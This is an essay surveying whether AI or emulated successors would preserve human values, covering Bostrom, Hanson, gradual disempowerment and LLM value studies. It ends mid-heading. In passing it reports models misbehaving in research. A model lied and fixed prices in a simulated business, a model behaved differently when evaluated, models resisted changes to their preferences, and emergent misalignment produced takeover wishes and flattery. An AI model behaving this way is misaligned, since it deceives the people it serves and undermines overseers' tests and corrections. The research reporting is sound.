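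An em's closeness to us is better judged by what it would still choose for its own sake than by how closely it matches the original brain. Suppose a firm edits its emulated lawyer one step at a time. It first removes her need for sleep, then her boredom. She still loves her friends and her music, and she is much closer to us than a machine that has learned only to draft contracts. Next the firm removes her grief, because she loses a day of work whenever a friend retires, and then the attachment that caused it. Finally it removes her interest in everything except contracts. Most of her neurons may still match the original's, but she would want the same things as the drafting machine, and an AI trained from scratch that cared about people would now be closer to us than she is.

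By the standard of what people want now, the serious loss comes when the firm removes her attachment, or perhaps her grief. The firm could test reflective endorsement directly by restarting the original lawyer, giving her all the facts and time to think, and asking her about each edit. She might welcome the end of boredom and refuse the rest. Judged by happiness alone, the final version could be as good as the original if the edits left her able to feel and she enjoyed her contracts enough.

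Ems might not keep their lead over AI for long even if nobody edited them in this way. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation is not a stable resting point, though it might help people build safe AI. Hanson also expects other kinds of AI to match ems eventually. He told Wright that human-like minds might still keep some jobs, because evolution had spent millions of years organising the brain efficiently, while human-written software quickly becomes hard to maintain. If so, employers would keep the brain for its efficient organisation, which gives them no reason to preserve the lawyer's affection for her friends.

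## Competition that erodes consciousness and leisure

An employer who runs an emulated lawyer because her brain is efficient would replace any part of it if he found a cheaper substitute. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered where such replacements could lead. He described two futures in which our descendants become ever more capable but lose most of what makes life worth living. Bostrom was arguing against the view that evolution, having turned microbes into humans, will keep producing better beings.

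### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the scenario Bostrom called the "mindless outsourcers", people have uploaded their minds and can copy and edit them. An upload who is slow at arithmetic buys a software module that does it better. Later she buys modules for translation, negotiation and planning, because specialists can perfect each one and sell it to millions of customers. A biological brain has to keep all its abilities in one skull, but software modules could exchange results in a standard format. The most productive firm might then be a network of modules with no whole person in it. Uploads who insisted on doing their own thinking would earn less and make fewer copies of themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared such a world to "a Disneyland without children", since its economy would eventually contain nobody who experienced anything if only whole minds are conscious.

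In the scenario Bostrom called "all work and no fun", everyone remains conscious. People enjoy jokes, dancing, sport and conversation because these tastes were useful to their ancestors or came with other traits that were. If a taste stopped helping anyone to earn or reproduce, people without it would multiply faster. Bostrom feared that the fittest way of life might be ceaseless, dull labour for tiny improvements in output.

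| | Mindless outsourcers | All work and no fun |
|---|---|---|
| What disappears | Consciousness | Play, art and other enjoyments |
| What the economy must be like | Networks of modules produce more than whole minds for the same cost | An extra hour of work always adds output |
| What else must be true | Such networks are not conscious | Enjoyment no longer helps anyone to work, learn or win allies |

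Both scenarios also need minds that differ in ways they can pass on, enough time for the differences to matter, and no authority able to stop the more productive types from spreading.

Bostrom noted that a type can be "outcompeted" in two senses: its share of resources can shrink, or it can lose the resources it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups start equally rich, and that people who never rest double their wealth every 10 years while people who enjoy themselves double theirs every 11. After 110 years, the people who enjoy themselves are 1,024 times richer than they were at the start but own only a third of all wealth. After 1,100 years, they own about a thousandth. They could still live splendidly if the others respected their property. But if we judge the future by how much of the universe goes to something worthwhile, nearly all of its potential value has been lost.

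Bostrom considered two remedies. A society could try to prevent joyless or unconscious competitors from arising, but it would have to inspect every new mind, because even one that escaped detection could multiply. Or it could change the economic incentives, for example by taxing unconscious firms and subsidising conscious people. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concluded that the policy would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Bostrom (2006) wrote in *What is a singleton?* that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not.

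### The present as an exception

People in rich countries have plenty of leisure and far fewer children than they could afford. This seems to be evidence against Bostrom's fears, but Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* that it is a brief exception. Income per person has risen only because the economy has grown faster than the population. If income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our descendants could reach only about 10^70 atoms in that time, so growth must slow down. Groups that want large families, such as the Hutterites, already grow much faster than the people around them. Unless some central power limits births, Hanson expects such groups to outgrow the economy until most people live near subsistence.

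Hanson calls our era a "dream time" because wealth lets us act on false beliefs and unadaptive values with little harm to ourselves. Much of what Bostrom wants to save depends on this slack. But Hanson expects our descendants, though poor, to be basically happy. He compares them to our foraging ancestors, who also lived near subsistence and still told stories, danced and played music around the campfire. So poverty alone need not eliminate leisure. The all-work scenario also requires that another hour of work always bring in more, which was not true for a forager who had already caught enough for the day.

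Hanson's model of space settlement shows how competition could use up resources as well as leisure. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined colonists who settle "oases" such as stars, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards the next oases. The first seed to arrive takes possession, since nobody can enforce property rights ahead of ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is:

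G = R ÷ (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, C is the amount needed to launch each one, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. If G is greater than 1, some colonists can leave earlier or fly further, accept fewer surviving seeds, and still get ahead of everyone else. Their descendants then form the new leading edge. This can continue until G falls to 1. At that point, a colony with enough resources for a million seeds launches all of them on journeys so demanding that only one arrives.

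At the leading edge of a colonisation wave, selection leaves colonists who mainly value whatever keeps them there. Those who fall behind but keep the same preferences will hurry after the wave instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The trunks affect how much would be lost, because patient settlers with other values could use what the racers left. Hanson admitted he had not considered such slower waves very carefully. He estimated that a second wave travelling at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would reach less than half of its volume, since 0.79³ is about 0.49, but even half of an enormous region could hold a great deal of good life.

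The model also depends on many generations of colonists having varied values and the freedom to act on them. *Space races*, a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's relatively short trips with long-distance settlement, which takes few generations and so gives selection fewer chances to act. In Hanson's later work (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they do not coordinate, he expects colonists to compete like wild animals and cooperate only within small groups.

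### Firms that stop needing people

Bostrom began with uploaded humans, but the same pressures could act on AI systems that were never human. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection: they vary, later versions keep features of earlier ones, and some features help a system spread. In his hypothetical example, most firms instruct their AIs not to break the law, but a few tell them only not to get caught. The AIs with the looser rule have more options and earn more, so other firms copy them. People also stop checking the AIs' work because checking takes time. Hendrycks expects the most influential AIs to end up "selfish", pursuing their own interests with little regard for humans.

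But developers and customers also select which AI systems get copied. If they copied only honest and obedient ones, they would be doing roughly what Belyaev did with his foxes. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where buyers cannot see the trait they want to avoid, since a firm that profits from undetected fraud has little reason to replace the AI responsible.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a loss of human control that requires no selfish AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can put pressure on both by refusing to cooperate. As AI takes over these roles, that pressure weakens. These losses of influence also reinforce each other. Firms that no longer depend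 on human workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws may favour more automation. Governments funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they can ignore citizens whose taxes they do not need.

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, described the economic part of this process in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay that gives his own views, not the company's. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than any human rival could, even one with AI assistance. If human managers only slow the firm down, they have a strong incentive to hand over control. When managers everywhere do the same, the market may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people, even though each decision makes sense by itself and nobody intends the result.

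Ball says that many people in the AI industry quietly regard this outcome as inevitable, and he rejects it. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the Harvard lecture behind the essay, he proposed restricting some AI knowledge to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The Salient objected that this could create a monopoly that harms everyone else. Bostrom's singleton raises the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone with enough power to restrain competition can also misuse it.

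None of these accounts settles how valuable such a future would be. Ball allows that the machines might think highly of humans and make them rich. An economy beyond human control might be full of machines that enjoy their existence, or it might contain no conscious beings at all.

### Does consciousness come with competence?

Competition will remove consciousness only if rivals can do better without it. If consciousness is inseparable from abilities they need to win, they will have to keep it. If it uses energy without helping them compete, they will remove it. If it uses no resources and has no effect, selection will neither favor nor remove it, and its survival will depend on how engineers happen to build their systems.

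Evolution provides some evidence that consciousness comes with useful abilities. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett points out that octopuses and humans both descend from a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, consciousness probably arose at least twice, in very different brains. Barnett infers that consciousness is unlikely to be rare, and that AIs trained to cope with complex physical environments may face a similar pressure to develop it.

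This argument is reasonable for a single AI that controls a robot. It applies less well to Bostrom's modules. Octopuses and humans each had one body to control and could not outsource their planning to another animal's brain, so their evolution doesn't show whether a market of specialists would outperform a whole mind. The main theories of consciousness differ on whether such a market would be conscious, and some imply that no digital mind could be.

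| Theory | What consciousness requires | One highly capable AI or em | A market of narrow modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A system broadcasts information to many specialised processes at once | Probably conscious | Probably not, if modules send results only to their customers |
| Multiple drafts | Many parallel processes shape memory, speech and action, with no central stage | Probably conscious | Possibly, to some degree |
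| Higher-order | A mind represents its own mental states | Conscious if it monitors itself in the right way | Unclear, because one module may monitor another |
| Integrated information | The physical parts of a system strongly affect one another as a whole | Hardly or not at all on ordinary computers | Hardly or not at all on ordinary computers |
| Biological | The system has certain properties of living things | Not conscious | Not conscious |

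Barnett's essay relies on the global workspace and multiple drafts theories, the ones most favourable to his conclusion. A workspace also seems useful, since a mind facing a new problem cannot know in advance which of its abilities will help. Firms that handle new problems might therefore keep some conscious minds even if they used unconscious modules for routine work. The number would depend on how much of the economy's work was routine.

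Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is more worrying because it makes consciousness depend on a system's physical structure, so two machines could behave identically when only one of them was conscious. Larissa Albantakis and colleagues (2014) found that simple simulated creatures evolved more integration in more complex environments, because integration let them do more with a few parts. That advantage would shrink for engineers who could add parts cheaply.

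In *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If he or Tononi is right, a human who uploads her mind to an ordinary computer may end her own experience before any competition begins. Her emulation would then be no better than an unconscious AI if we judge by happiness, though it might still work for things she valued. The lives of descendants who kept biological brains would have far more value, but those descendants might struggle to compete.

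Experiments have not settled which theory of consciousness is right. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of rival theories, published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory. The researchers measured brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images, and the results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether competition would preserve consciousness.

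### Would art and play survive?

Leisure is a more obvious competitive disadvantage than consciousness, because it usually takes time away from work. It might survive if it also did something useful. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and people may likewise show intelligence, energy or wealth through jokes, music and expensive parties. If future minds still had to prove their quality to partners or employers, they might keep making art.

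Bostrom doubted that this would be enough. Minds made of software might prove their abilities using fewer resources, for instance by letting others inspect them. Extravagant displays also need not be worth anything in themselves, so selection for them could fill the future with waste as easily as with music. *Superintelligence* gives the example of the potlatches of the Kwakiutl people on Canada's Pacific coast, where chiefs competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

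Play also helps young animals learn, and rest restores tired minds. Biological descendants would still need both, so competition could reduce their leisure but probably not abolish it. Ems would need less of either, since each copy starts out trained and a rested copy can replace a tired one.

### Expanding first and enjoying it later

Someone who cares about leisure or happiness might be able to keep up with competitors by postponing both. Carl Shulman made this argument about space settlement in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast, because they could wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

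The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry an extra instruction to create good lives later. A probe would already hold huge stores of data for navigation and manufacturing, so the instruction might increase its data by one part in a billion, and the data would be only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman estimated that the extra load might slow the journey by one part in a trillion, so that when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance collisions with dust would matter more. In an infinite universe even this delay would eventually be decisive, but cosmic expansion limits the race to a finite number of galaxies by putting the rest permanently out of reach. If the two civilisations split the accessible galaxies evenly, the result could be half as good as a universe that the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

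Shulman's argument weakens Bostrom's outsourcing scenario even if unconscious machines always outcompete conscious ones, because people could send unconscious probes that later create conscious beings. Consciousness might almost vanish for millions of years and then return on a vast scale.

Hanson accepted the reasoning, provided that patient settlers controlled a large share of the initial frontier, and added that the plan would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. But somebody has to program it before the race begins, and managers who automate their firms one decision at a time may never do so. The plan also fails if competition continues after the galaxies are full, because settlers who must use all their resources to defend themselves against their neighbours will have none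 left for happy lives. And people who value leisure in their own lifetimes would not benefit from leisure that begins a billion years later.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considered a more general version of the same idea. The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an equivalent strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that its owner can later use for any purpose. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra piece never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one.

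Christiano starts with a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that humans could divide into 99 groups, each as powerful as the AI. If every group acquired influence as effectively as the AI did, each should end up with the same share as the AI, and humans would keep 99%. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* describes the underlying model as two phases in which agents first maximise their influence and later use it to fulfil their values, which is also the Eudaimonians' plan.

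Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that a large share of influence does not guarantee people a large share of what they really want. If people care less about the distant future than the AI does, they will spend more now and end up with less. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI only a one-time advantage, but Dai replied that even one such loss could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. Dai added that humans may be unable to copy a complicated strategy because they don't understand it. Christiano agreed that human mistakes were a danger, and worried especially that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed a good idea at the time.

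Biological humans are also handicapped by their need for food, air and a tolerable climate while the competition lasts. An AI without these needs could threaten to destroy the biosphere, a threat humans could not credibly make. Humans could avoid some of this disadvantage by letting machines compete for them, but the plan would depend on those machines keeping their owners' values.

Copying a winning strategy may also mean becoming a different kind of being. A group that defeats the mindless outsourcers by outsourcing everything too will keep its influence, but it may have no conscious members left to enjoy it. The group loses less if its machines have reliable instructions to bring conscious life back.

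### Value that nobody aims at

Competition might leave room for good lives even if nobody planned them, because working minds might enjoy their work. Christiano warned that comparing AIs to our children was no more accurate than comparing them to corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit. Barnett replied that such an AI might still be conscious. From a utilitarian point of view, a person's satisfaction from a luxury watch is not obviously better than a machine's satisfaction from a paperclip. If happiness is what matters, a civilisation of contented paperclip-makers would be very valuable.

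Barnett then argued that humans who controlled AI would not necessarily produce more happiness than unaligned AI would. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and they often create other conscious creatures for meat. Whether the AIs that served them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper, and much the same would be true in an economy run by unaligned AI. Happiness would be a by-product in both futures, and Barnett saw no strong reason to expect more of it in the human one.

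Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with him. Greenblatt thinks most value would come from people or AIs who deliberately try to create it, and much less from by-products. Similarly, a power station designed to heat a city produces far more heat from the same fuel than a steel factory gives off as a by-product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary economic activity yields 1 unit of value per galaxy and deliberate effort yields 1,000. A civilisation that spends 1% of its resources on that effort gets about 11 units per galaxy, 10 of them from the 1%, while one that spends nothing on it gets 1. Humans could then have a large advantage over unaligned AIs that made no such effort, even if, as Barnett points out, few people are utilitarians. The utilitarian minority would also face little competition for distant galaxies from people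 who mostly wanted a nicer house than their neighbours.

However, unaligned AIs might also try to create happy lives. Barnett expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up many human moral concepts, and thinks some might care about this more than humans do. If they spent 2% of their resources on it, they would do about twice as well as the humans in the example. Deliberate concern also matters for preventing suffering, which can be a by-product of economic activity. An economy that ran on miserable workers would have negative value unless somebody cared enough to change it.

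How much inherited values matter also depends on how much competition lets agents spend on anything except growth. If rivals drive out everyone who spends on other things, hardly anybody will be able to aim at value, and nearly all the value that remains will be a by-product of growth. Posthuman descendants and AI successors would then produce similar amounts of value if they ran similar minds, whatever their ancestors had cared about. If competition leaves some slack, or patient agents can spend freely once the race is over, each lineage's inherited values will again make a large difference.

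## AI systems trained on human writing

An AI system that learns from human writing inherits something from people, even though it has no human genes and isn't a copy of anyone's brain. Its developers train it on billions of texts in which people give advice, tell jokes, pray, quarrel and fall in love. AI successors of this kind might have values much closer to ours than those of a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips. How close would depend on which values they learn in training and whether they keep them as they become more powerful.

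### Descendants by culture

Hanson thinks this inheritance makes AI systems our descendants in a literal sense. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he takes his definition from the general theory of Darwinian selection. A thing's descendants are later things that resemble it because it caused them to, and that tend to cause further things like themselves. DNA is only one way this happens. By this definition, a novelist's descendants include her books and the authors who imitate them. A computer virus that copies itself also starts a lineage, though probably a short one. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI systems to do well on all four criteria, because they are already absorbing nearly everything in our culture that they can.

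He had argued for cultural inheritance in his Quillette essay, saying that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years. Developers now give AI systems tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and he expects those systems to pass the same tendencies on to the AIs they help to build. He compared people who fear such successors to someone who would ban space travel because settlers in space might one day outnumber and attack the people of Earth. Those settlers would be people's future children, and since none exist yet, they are not rivals to anyone.

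One reader replied that Hanson had given no reason to care about such descendants. People care about their biological children because of instinct and tradition, and calling AI systems descendants does not transfer that feeling. This is a good objection. A man whose hateful posts inspire thousands of imitators has many descendants in Hanson's sense, but if he comes to regret the posts, he will wish he had none. The comparison with space has a similar gap, because settlers would take human bodies and feelings with them, and whether AI systems have anything equivalent is the point in dispute. Hanson can fairly answer that he ranks descendants partly by how much they inherit. But then his argument depends on which features AI systems inherit, and calling them descendants does not establish that.

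### How a text predictor could acquire values

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, they give it the beginning of a text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust it to improve the prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model can continue the story well only if it has some representation of what David wants and what he might do about it. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can write the part of a kind person, a cruel one or a robot from a film.

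During later training, developers give the model conversations with users and strengthen the responses they prefer. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think this mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model can already play. Anthropic's short introduction to this theory, *persona selection model*, adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

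Barnett expects AIs to pick up human moral concepts through pretraining. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that these concepts would probably influence an AI's preferences even if its developers failed to give it the values they intended, so its preferences would probably not be random. He admits that an AI could have human concepts without human preferences.

In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Christiano compared AI successors to corporations, which raises a related doubt. *thinking about morally valuable unaligned ai*, a later summary of his argument, describes these corporations as powerful and mostly indifferent to humans in general. The comparison is a better reply to Barnett than the paperclip-maker is, because a corporation is also full of human concepts. Everyone who works for it may love their family and hate cruelty, but the firm can still harm families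 and act cruelly in pursuit of profit.

Marks and colleagues describe an experiment that resembles this case. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business and maximise its profits. The model agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied to suppliers to reduce its costs. But the researchers had given it profit as a goal, so the result is weak evidence that it valued profit for its own sake. Many human managers have done the same under similar instructions. The experiment does show that a model with detailed knowledge of human ethics may still cheat when its task rewards cheating.

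### Measuring an AI's preferences

If an AI system had no values of its own, its choices might be inconsistent, changing with the wording of each question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and asked which event it preferred.

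Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the choices formed cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three. The largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The researchers also tried to place all the events on a single scale of value, using this equation:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an event's average value to the model, σ² (the variance) is how much that value varies from one question to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. If two events have average values of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The scale predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire,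 the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

The larger the models were, the more their rankings resembled one another, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, Barnett is right that pretraining does not produce random goals.

However, some of the results would appal most people. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked directly, it might deny favouring any nationality. Few people would endorse such a ranking after careful thought, so the preferences it had learned from human text were not good, even though they were not random. Larger models also ranked futures in which their own preferences had changed lower than smaller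 models did, though they were more opposed to gaining power by force. These results came only from questions with two options. A model might answer such questions consistently because it had learned stable associations with certain words, yet not act on its answers if it had real power.

### Values in ordinary conversation

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 conversations between Claude and real users from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the response depended more on judgement than fact. Another Claude model then listed the values that seemed to guide each response, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. It found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

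Claude supported the user's values far more often than it opposed them. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when someone wanted harmful or unethical material. In those cases it appealed to principles such as honesty and preventing harm. It also repeated the user's values in about a fifth of its supportive responses, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether this was proper responsiveness or flattery. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all the value labels they checked, but a Claude model labeling another Claude's responses may be inclined to see helpfulness in them. The study also covers models that Anthropic has since replaced.

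These values are decent by the standard of what people want now, but they are mostly the values of a good employee. Helpfulness and professionalism are ways to serve someone else's aims. AI successors would direct the future themselves, and an AI that valued only helpfulness would have little basis for deciding what to do with a galaxy if nobody asked it for anything. The long list does include playfulness, artistic expression and emotional depth. But Claude mostly expressed its values in response to requests, so the study is poor evidence of which ones it would pursue on its own.

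### How a narrow lesson changes a whole character

Later training can change an AI's character far more than its developers intend. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. As Marks and colleagues recount, a language model trained to write code with security flaws went on to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither. According to Marks and colleagues, a person who secretly puts flaws in someone's code is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so the training makes the model's whole character more malicious. Training on nearly the same examples does not have this effect when the user asks for flawed code, because following a request is no sign of malice.

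Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such lessons spread. They trained five language models to give dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other subjects, including cooking and home repairs. They converted the share of dangerous answers on each subject into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The positions followed nearly the same straight line for all five models:

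position on a new subject ≈ α + β × position on the trained subject

A larger β means that the lesson spreads more. For medicine and home repairs, β was 0.63 when the researchers changed only the model's first three layers of processing, and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. If dangerous medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, dangerous answers about home repairs that started at 16% would rise to about 36% in the first case and 26% in the second. The line was less reliable for models that the researchers had left out when fitting it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the misbehaviour was broad but affected some questions much more than others.

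The bad character seems to come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in a model that had never received the bad training. Adding the pattern artificially made up to 45.4% of the model's answers misaligned. Blocking it during bad training reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so the block may simply have prevented learning in general. Nadaf tested only one model of modest size.

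People's values are rarely so tightly connected. A doctor who starts giving careless advice does not usually stop loving her children, because that love does not depend on what kind of doctor she thinks she is. An AI's kindness may depend much more on which character its training has selected. If so, AI successors would be both easier to correct and easier to corrupt than human descendants.

### Learning from stories about AI

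A model that plays an AI assistant can draw on everything people have written about AI, including stories in which machines turn on their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how much this matters by training four small language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The researchers added invented documents to the training text of the other two, making up about 1% of it. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then gave each model scenarios in which it chose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals.

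| Training text | Harmful choices in situations like those in the added documents | Harmful choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so the 45% and 51% figures may partly reflect chance. The fall to 9% is much harder to explain that way. The researchers then gave all four models the same later training and told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text 34%. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure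 may have made bad behaviour easier to train away.

These results complicate Barnett's argument, because human writing also contains the paperclip story. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which someone began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with the statement that its goal was to make paperclips. They think it must have taken the idea from stories about AI, because nothing in its later training could have rewarded such a goal. Learning from human culture makes an AI's values less random, but the AI can pick up the goals we fear as well as our ideals.

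### Preferences without a drive

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that these experiments show real values. He argues that values began with the need of living things to keep themselves alive. An animal that runs out of water will search for more, and natural selection has given it thirst, fear and pain to guide it. A language model does nothing to maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops, and people have to restore the supply. Heylighen concludes that AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", so we should not fear that they will want to enslave or exterminate us.

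He also gives a reason to expect those acquired preferences to be human. Any intelligent system faces far more possible actions than it could evaluate, so it needs some sense of what is relevant. Language models get theirs from human text, which contains human values as well as facts. This partly supports Barnett, but a system also needs to know what matters to people in order to manipulate them, so this knowledge does not guarantee goodwill.

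The origin of a preference is also a poor guide to its strength. A monk who gives up food, sex and family for his faith learned that faith from other people, yet it overrides drives that evolution gave him. An AI can do harm without a drive to survive. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in the simulated business because of a goal someone else had given it.

Even if Heylighen is right, his argument is more reassuring about violence than about whether a future with AI successors would be worth having. He thinks AI systems have no feelings, because nothing can go well or badly for something with no life to maintain. If people gradually handed over the economy to such systems, it could end up as empty of feeling as Bostrom's world of mindless outsourcers, even if the machines had acquired many human preferences.

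A model's statements about itself cannot settle whether it feels anything. Anthropic reported in its system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that Claude expressed distress at repeated requests for harmful material and joy on completing difficult technical work. Marks and colleagues think such language appears because the model predicts what a human in that position would say. Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer, although it had no body.

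### Breeding obedient machines

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. On this view, developers select AI systems much as Belyaev selected his foxes. Heylighen similarly argues that natural selection favours selfishness because animals compete for food and mates, whereas customers choose AI systems that are useful to them. He expects this selection to produce submissive machines with no wish to dominate anyone.

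The comparison helps answer the claim that competition must make AIs selfish, but it has weaknesses. Unlike Belyaev's foxes, which did not know that anyone was testing them, language models can learn to behave differently during tests. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on documents that claimed it added certain notes to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the notes when it was told, or could work out, that someone was evaluating it. This habit was harmless, but a model could learn to hide a dangerous one in the same way, and developers who selected the best-behaved models would then miss it.

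Selection for pleasing people can also produce flattery instead of concern. Heylighen warns that chatbots have encouraged users' delusions, and that some people have become psychotic or killed themselves as a result. Mukherjee and colleagues found that excessive flattery spreads even more readily than dangerous advice. Models that learned to flatter people who asked legal questions did so almost as often on other subjects. A sheepdog that wanted only its owner's approval might still look after the sheep because the owner can count them, but a user who wants to hear that he is right has no similar way to check an AI that agrees with him.

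Domestication also requires a breeder who stays in charge. If AI successors designed the next generation of AIs, as Hanson expects, humans would no longer choose which systems were copied. Traits that people had selected for their own benefit might then disappear, unless the systems valued them for some other reason.

### Would the character survive greater power?

All the measurements so far come from systems that people could retrain or switch off. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model's goals belong entirely to the character it plays. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. If so, developers can make AI successors good by giving them a good character. On another view, the model is like an actor with hidden goals who behaves kindly only while that is useful, so the values that Huang and colleagues recorded could be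 a performance.

Some evidence supports the first view. Researchers who compare models before and after further training find that many internal patterns keep roughly the same meaning. One pattern that made GPT-4o misbehave was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. But patterns reused from pretraining may be the easiest to recognise, so researchers could be missing others that come from further training.

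Developers could also change the character without meaning to. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* cites *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which developers eventually spend more computing power on training AIs to complete tasks than on pretraining. The forecast predicts that this will distort the model's existing character. The concern is reasonable, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people would write, while task training rewards it for results. If a company trained an AI negotiator for years and rewarded only the money it saved, the AI would still need to understand friendship in detail to know when a supplier will make a concession for an old friend, but nothing in its training would reward it for being a friend to anyone.

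## An AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal

An AI negotiator that wanted only money would lack nearly all human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a much smaller error could leave the future with just as little of value. *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are derived in detail from human morals and from the standards people use to revise them.

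### A single missing value

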